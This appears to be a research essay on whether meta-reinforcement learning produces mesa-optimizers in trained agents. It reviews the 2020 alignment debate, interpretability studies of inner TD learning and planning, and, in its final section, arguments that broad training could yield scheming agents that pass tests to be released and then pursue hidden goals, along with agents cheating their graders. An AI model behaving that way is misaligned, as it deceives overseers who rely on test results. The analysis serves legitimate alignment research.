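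Even if training stops short of the optimum, the theory suggests that when an agent sometimes gathers information, and doing so raises its return on the training tasks, updates will tend to make it do so more often. This prediction is limited to the training tasks, with the rewards and observations the agent had there, and doesn't specify how much the agent's behavior will change.

Whether training encourages exploration can also depend on what the agent already does. Suppose that after trying arm 2, an agent responds correctly to the result in a fraction q of trials, and in the rest goes back to arm 1 whatever happened. Trying arm 2 first then earns 1.15 + 0.095q over two pulls, which is more than the 1.2 from pulling arm 1 twice only if q is above 53%. Below that, training discourages exploration even though the optimal agent explores, and an agent that stops exploring gets no practice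 at using the results.

A pretrained model may start on the right side of this threshold for some kinds of evidence but not others. It can usually understand an error message, so training can reinforce the command that produced it. If it uses numerical scores poorly, RL might teach it not to seek them. Training on the same tasks could therefore lead one model to seek more evidence and another to seek less.

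Even full Bayes-optimality would describe only what an agent does, so good exploration is weak evidence about the mechanism behind it. For two pulls on the two-armed machine, the optimal policy fits in a three-entry table: start with arm 2, stay if it gives a reward, and switch if it doesn't. A program could follow that table without representing a probability or comparing plans. Mikulik and colleagues' LSTMs also behaved optimally while storing the evidence differently from the optimal agent.

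A Bayes-optimal agent also need not have a goal that extends beyond the trial, because the objective counts reward only until the trial ends. One agent's goal might be to get as much reward as possible for as long as it runs, while another's might be only to finish the current task. If they act identically in every training trial, they earn the same return, and both can be Bayes-optimal.

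## In-context learning, meta-learning and mesa-optimization are different claims

Much of the worry about meta-RL concerns what happens inside the agent, which its behaviour alone doesn't reveal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented within the system. A *mesa-optimizer* is a trained network that does this. The *base objective* is the criterion that training uses, and the *mesa-objective* is the one that the network itself uses.

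By this definition, something can get good results without being an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle only because a person searched for a design that would. Likewise, a network might reliably reach a goal without running any search of its own, because gradient descent found weights that work.

### Six claims

The inference from "the agent learns in context" to "the agent is a mesa-optimizer" involves at least six claims, though people sometimes make it in one step. Evidence for one claim usually doesn't settle whether the next is true.

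| Claim | What would show it |
|---|---|
| The agent's behaviour depends on its context | It acts differently after a different history |
| Its performance improves with experience in context | It does better on later attempts, and the gain disappears when we delete the record of earlier ones |
| Training on many tasks produced this ability | A checkpoint from before that training lacks it, and so does a copy trained for as long on one task |
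| The mechanism is an inner RL algorithm driven by reward | The activations contain estimates of value that change with the rewards in the context, and altering them alters what the agent does next |
| The agent searches for ways to meet an objective it represents | We can find several candidate plans and their evaluations, and altering an evaluation alters the choice |
| That objective differs from the training objective and extends beyond the episode | The agent reliably gives up reward in this episode for something that pays off only after it ends |

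Whether a model does inner RL is largely independent of whether it does search. A chess program searches for moves but doesn't learn anything from reward during the game. Learning from reward is also possible without search, as in a simple bandit algorithm, which doesn't compare plans.

The last claim combines an objective that differs from the one in training with an objective that extends beyond the current episode, but an agent can have the first without the second. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors, in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to head for red objects instead, and then walk past a blue door. This objective differs from the one in training, but it may not cover anything after the maze ends.

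The multi-episode experiments support the claims about improvement and its origin. Kimi K3's improvement at new games depended on its record of earlier episodes. On Mastermind, ORBIT's training helped but single-episode RL didn't. Neither experiment included an analysis of the model's internals.

### The dispute of 2020

In 2020, Adam Scholl drew other alignment researchers' attention to a DeepMind result that seemed to reveal something about what happens inside a trained network. Matt Botvinick, DeepMind's director of neuroscience research, had described it in an interview. DeepMind researchers had used RL to train a recurrent network on a series of related tasks, and the network came to carry out a second RL algorithm in its activations. This line of work began with *Learning to reinforcement learn*.

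In one test, the researchers froze the network's weights and gave it bandits whose payouts alternated between stable and volatile periods. The network adjusted faster in the volatile periods, as people do, so its inner learning rate differed from the outer loop's. The researchers proposed that the brain's dopamine system similarly trains the prefrontal cortex to become a learning system itself.

Scholl was alarmed that nobody had set out to build the second learner. According to Botvinick, it appears whenever a system has a memory, is trained by RL and receives a sequence of related inputs. Scholl read this as a fairly clear example of mesa-optimization, and as tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce it.

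Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that the result follows from basic RL theory. The best policy for an unknown bandit must depend on past rewards. If RL works, it finds a policy close to the best one, so the trained network will adjust to its rewards. Shah compared this to an agent playing the video game Pong that looks at the ball before moving. He was willing to say that the network had learned a learning algorithm, but objected to anyone changing their mind because of it.

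Bayes' rule makes the objection precise. Evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by

P(evidence | hypothesis) / P(evidence | alternative)

A network that plays bandits well might search internally, or it might use fixed rules for updating and choosing. Successful training would produce good play in either case, so the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is about 1. Someone who gave internal search a 10% chance before reading about the experiment should still give it about 10%.

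Another participant gave an example of such a rule: nine times out of ten, pick the image that gave the best rewards over the last ten steps, and otherwise pick at random. Mikulik and colleagues' networks played bandits better than such a crude rule would, but a network can also play near-optimally by keeping accurate counts and applying a fixed formula to them.

Scholl answered that people who clearly knew RL theory had described these results in much the same terms. For example, Duan and colleagues wrote that their network implements its own RL algorithm. Scholl also doubted that their agent could reliably find the target in a new maze without doing something that deserves to be called searching. DeepMind had also run a test for planning.

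In that test, each of two choices usually leads to its own state but sometimes leads to the other one, and the states give different rewards. Suppose the agent makes a choice, lands in the less likely state and gets a reward. An agent that repeats rewarded choices will make the same choice again, but one that uses a model of the environment will switch, because the other choice leads to the rewarding state more often. The trained network behaved like an agent that uses a model.

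This is evidence that the network had learned how the task works, but it isn't strong evidence of search. A network could produce the same pattern without comparing any plans if it followed a fixed rule of repeating its choice after a likely transition with a reward or an unlikely transition without one, and switching otherwise.

In reply to the point about mazes, Shah said that the word "search" can be stretched too far. If any quick adaptation counts as search, every highly capable agent trained by RL is a mesa-optimizer by definition, and no experiment can make that more or less likely.

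Evan Hubinger, the first author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, largely agreed with Shah. Hubinger thought the result wasn't new and showed nothing about the network's internal structure, so it wasn't really evidence about mesa-optimization. Scholl found this hard to reconcile with the paper, which had described the DeepMind and RL² work as the closest machine learning had come to producing mesa-optimizers.

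I think the two statements are compatible.

A network trained on tasks where search would help is worth examining for search, even if its score can't show whether it searches. The DeepMind result shows that training on many tasks produced the networks' ability to adapt, because they started from random weights.

### Search and control

Abram Demski, who also took part in the dispute, had already questioned the definition behind it. His *Selection vs Control* (2019) separates two processes that people call optimization. *Selection* tries many options, gets feedback on each and outputs the best, so only the final choice counts. *Control* gets a single run in which every action counts and affects what is possible next.

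Demski's example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which can track its target and steer by a formula without comparing flight paths. It has a model of the world and reaches its target, but Hubinger and colleagues wouldn't call it an optimizer because their definition covers only selection. A chess program combines control and selection, since each move it plays counts in the real game, but it chooses that move by searching through many possible ones.

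A bandit agent is a controller on this view because it receives the reward from every pull. It may or may not perform selection internally.

A coding agent is harder to classify, because whether it searches "internally" depends partly on the definition. It could copy a project into three folders, try a different repair in each, run the tests and keep the repair that does best. This selection would happen in the sandbox, not in the weights. The agent could also write out three possible repairs in its reasoning and compare them there. Where the search happens matters in practice, because a person can read candidates in a transcript much more easily than in activations.

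Written reasoning also weakens one argument against learned search. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* points out that deep learning produces programs with a fixed amount of computation and puts little pressure on them to be short. A compact search procedure therefore has less of an advantage over a large collection of heuristics. But a language model's computation is fixed per token, so an agent that writes thousands of tokens before it acts can spread a search across them.

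Demski thinks a powerful controller could still be severely misaligned, though not through explicitly planned deception, and adds that nobody understands mesa-optimizers well enough to be confident about this.

### Locating a task or learning a new one

During the 2020 dispute, Demski drew a second distinction, between learning a task and *locating* it. Suppose a language model reads three sums with their answers and then solves a fourth. It may have learned addition from the three examples. More likely, it could already add and used the examples only to recognize that the task was addition, which is what Demski means by locating.

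There is no sharp boundary between the two. In one of Demski's examples, a model predicts the weather in a place where rain tends to last. After one rainy day it predicts another, which looks like learning from a single example, but the model is applying a fixed fact about the local climate. If the patterns themselves keep changing, a model that predicts them well looks more and more like a general learner.

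In the version of Frozen Lake with lettered commands, the agent is probably locating a game it already knows. Four letters can stand for four directions in only 24 ways, and training covers all of them, so the agent can succeed by working out which of the 24 games it is in. Finding out what one letter does leaves 6 possibilities, and finding out a second leaves 2. Learn2Play Bench comes closer to testing new learning, because a model is unlikely to have stored a rule that stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion.

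Demski cares about this because a model that only locates tasks stays near the behaviour that training shaped, whereas a model that learns on the fly can move further from it. Demski first called the DeepMind result significant evidence that mesa-optimization is common, but later called it a small amount of evidence. Demski still expected more trouble from learned goals than before, because Demski had found no reason why systems should stop moving from locating tasks towards learning on the fly. Shah thought this revised position was reasonable.

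### Learned optimization by default

*Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, makes the broadest claim of this kind. It treats RL² as a form of learned optimization, for which an agent needs observations that correlate with reward, observations that correlate with its own past actions, a memory, and a distribution of tasks. It argues that ordinary RL nearly always supplies all four.

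The first ingredient is a weaker requirement than the reward input in RL², so a test log would satisfy it. Conjecture also counts even a single maze as a distribution of tasks if the agent starts from random positions, or if its own random choices bring it to the same place with different memories. Conjecture concedes that this part of the argument is somewhat pedantic.

Agentic RL has all four ingredients, but they aren't sufficient. An agent playing the two-armed machines can have all four and still have nothing to adapt to if arm 1 is always better. There must also be something about the task that the agent needs to know but can't see. A random starting position doesn't meet this condition if the agent can see it.

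The ingredients also don't determine how much of its experience an agent learns to use. Mittal and colleagues' single-game agent learned to use feedback within one number-guessing game, but not to use what ten games had in common.

Conjecture says that RL² isn't dangerous in itself and that the concern is planning. It offers three reasons to expect planning from larger systems, and calls them weak indications:

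- Some RL agents already behave as if they plan.
- The human prefrontal cortex is heavily involved in planning, and there is evidence that it works like an RL² system.
- The Bayesian objective that RL² agents implicitly optimize has a structure like that of a planning algorithm.

Conjecture finds the last of these the most convincing. It starts from a formula in Ortega and colleagues' work, which for a finite set of tasks reads

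P(a | h) = Σ P(a | M, h) · P(M | h)

Here h is the history so far, and P(a | M, h) is the probability that a is the best action if the task is M. An agent could approximate the sum by imagining a few tasks that fit its history, working out the best action in each and weighing the results. Conjecture notes that this resembles planning, but that an agent might instead learn heuristics that approximate the sum at once.

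Taken literally, the formula also gives the diagnostic zero probability on the server with two equally likely configurations. The best action for an agent that knows the configuration is always one of the two repairs, so an agent following the formula picks each repair with probability 0.5 and succeeds half the time. To see why the diagnostic is worth running, an agent would have to predict what it will know afterwards. The Bellman equation for the Bayes-adaptive MDP includes this prediction, but the outer loop can do that computation in advance. Duff described this as compiling a learning strategy and then loading it into an agent.

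One commenter objected that this matters little for safety. The commenter expects dangerous AI to come from systems with a planning algorithm written by people, and doubts that an agent without one could become capable enough to deceive anybody. If a system with a hand-written planner also learned to plan better, the commenter would compare that to a person reading a book on operations management. The post's author replied that a learned planner might be much better than a hand-written one, but was not confident about this.

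The commenter's premise looks weaker than it did in 2023, because language agents now carry out repairs over hundreds of tool calls without a hand-written search over plans. The commenter could still be right that learning to plan doesn't give a model a new goal.

### One word for several mechanisms

Part of the disagreement is about what "mesa-optimization" means. Hubinger and colleagues use it to mean searching for something that scores well on an objective the system represents, while Conjecture counts any inner RL algorithm as learned optimization. Some machine-learning papers, such as *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), use the word for a computation inside the network that resembles gradient descent on the examples in its context.

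Linear regression shows how little that can involve. Suppose the context contains inputs xᵢ with outputs yᵢ, and the network has to predict the output for a new input x. Start with a weight vector of zero and take one gradient step of size α on half the sum of squared errors. The new weights are α Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction is

α Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

This is a sum of the earlier outputs, each multiplied by how closely its input matches the new one. A simplified attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from earlier text, can compute this sum, so the network can get the result of a gradient step without changing its weights.

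Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as an optimizer, so a network that ran many such steps might meet their definition. But its objective would be to fit the numbers in its context, which gives us no reason to expect it to make plans about anything else. Finding "mesa-optimization" in this sense is therefore not evidence for the kind that worries AI risk researchers.

### Evidence of inner reinforcement learning

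To find out whether a model runs an RL algorithm inside, researchers have to look at its activations. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, did this with Llama 3 70B. They looked for signs of *Q-learning*, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from each action in each state. After each step it computes a *temporal-difference error*

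δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where the maximum is over the next actions a′. It then adds a fraction of δ to the old estimate. The outer loop of RL² uses a similar one-step surprise to assign credit, but here the question is whether the model computes one while it reads.

In the first task, Llama chooses left or right to enter one of two states, earning nothing for that choice, and then chooses again for a reward. Suppose the best reward in the left-hand state is 10, the model has already learned this, and γ is 0.9. Going left for the first time then gives an error of 0 + 9 − 0 = 9, so the estimate for "left" rises before any reward arrives. A learner that counts only immediate reward gets an error of 0 and learns no preference between the states.

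Llama played 30 episodes in each of 100 runs, with random actions in the first seven episodes. It did better than chance and often found the best policy, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed at roughly chance level. Q-learning predicted the large model's choices better than a learner that counts only immediate reward (negative log-likelihood of 2,729 versus 2,864, where lower is better), but the fit is modest. If these figures cover the 4,600 choices that Llama made itself, Q-learning gave the actual choice a typical probability of about 55%, compared with about 54% for the immediate-reward learner. Some of the prediction error is unavoidable, because Demircan and colleagues sampled Llama's choices at random from its predicted probabilities.

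They then trained *sparse autoencoders* on the activations. These are small networks that re-express a long list of activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. In the 34th of Llama's 80 layers, one feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error. With so many features, some correlation would turn up by chance, so switching the feature off was the more important test. When they did, Llama performed significantly worse and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Switching off the layer's least correlated feature did not make its choices less like Q-learning.

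The second task used a five-by-five grid. Llama read the moves and rewards of a separate Q-learning agent and predicted that agent's next move. It predicted better with the true rewards than with random ones, so it was using the rewards. Switching off four features, each with a correlation of at least 0.75, made Llama's predictions significantly worse, while switching off four unrelated features made little difference.

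This is fairly good evidence that a language model can compute something like a temporal-difference error and use it, but it doesn't show that agentic RL creates such a mechanism. Demircan and colleagues attribute it to training on next-token prediction, so a model may have an inner RL algorithm before any agentic RL begins. They studied only one model, trained new autoencoders for each task, and didn't work out how the model computes the signal.

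The third experiment shows why even a clear signal of this kind wouldn't show that a model has a goal. Llama read a random walk through a network of 15 named points, with no rewards, and predicted the next point. Features again tracked a temporal-difference error, this time for predictions about which points would come up later. The highest correlation was 0.60, compared with 0.18 for a simpler measure of surprise. Switching off one feature lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. The maximum possible is about 25%, because the walk picks at random among each point's neighbours, of which there are about four. So the model uses this sort of computation to predict text even when there is no reward.

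Researchers could test what a stage of agentic RL adds by repeating the first two experiments on checkpoints from before and after it. If the later checkpoint tracked value more accurately, and switching off the relevant features hurt its choices more, RL would have strengthened the inner algorithm. Since a coding agent isn't shown its score, researchers would also have to check whether test results drive the same features.

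### Evidence of planning in Sokoban

The best evidence of learned search comes from small networks that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Guez and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks on it with RL, without a hand-written planning algorithm. The agents solved more puzzles when they had extra time to compute before moving, as we would expect if they were planning. Conjecture cites this work but calls the evidence weak because it is only about behaviour.

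Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) later studied the activations of such a network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They trained simple classifiers to predict from the activations where the agent would go and which way it would push the boxes. The classifiers could recover planned routes before the agent followed them. The network extended and revised these routes as it computed, in a way that resembled searching forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the researchers changed the activations to represent a different route, the agent's behaviour changed to match.

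That is much stronger evidence of planning than good play alone, because it identifies the plan and shows that the plan affects what the agent does. It is less clear whether the network also represents an objective separately from its routes. The result doesn't depend on meta-RL, since Sokoban hides nothing from the agent and the network can learn to plan just because the puzzles are hard. As far as anyone has shown, it uses its plans to solve the puzzle, which is what training rewarded.

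### From broad training to scheming

Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer *deceptively aligned* if it understands the base objective and pursues it only as a means to some other end. Researchers now often call this *scheming*. For example, an agent might pass every test so that its developer releases it, and then pursue its own goal.

We can extend the work above into two arguments for expecting scheming from broad agentic RL. The first, which builds on Conjecture's reasoning, is that broad RL produces an inner learner, larger inner learners will plan, and an agent that can plan can also plan against its overseers. The second, which builds on Demski's, is that agents trained on many tasks learn on the fly, so training constrains their behaviour less, and they may end up capably pursuing something nobody intended. Neither Conjecture nor Demski presents the argument as proof of scheming.

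| Claim | Argument from planning | Argument from learning on the fly |
|---|---|---|
| Performance improves with experience in context | Well supported | Well supported |
| Agentic RL produced this ability | Assumed; pretraining may have done so | Not needed, if some stage of training did |
| An inner RL algorithm is responsible | Inferred from the training conditions | Not needed |
| The agent searches for ways to meet an objective | Inferred from weak indications, with better support from Sokoban | Assumed when the argument reaches scheming |
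| The objective differs from the training objective | Assumed | Argued to be possible |
| The objective extends beyond the episode | Assumed | Assumed |

Both arguments depend most on the assumption in the last row. An agent whose only goal is to satisfy the current grader has nothing to gain from its developer's decision next month. It may cheat on a task, as an agent that pursues visible tests might, but it has no reason to behave well now to gain a later opportunity. The experiments on o3 found greater sensitivity to what the grader rewards, which an agent could have without caring about anything after the rollout.

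Meta-RL doesn't explain why an agent would have a long-term goal. A rollout gets no credit for what happens in later sessions, so training would discourage an agent from giving up reward now to improve them. But an agent that already had a long-term goal might conclude that scoring well now serves it best, and its reward would then not distinguish it from an agent without such a goal. The goal would have to come from somewhere else, such as pretraining on text by people who have long-term goals, or training that rewards results across many sessions.
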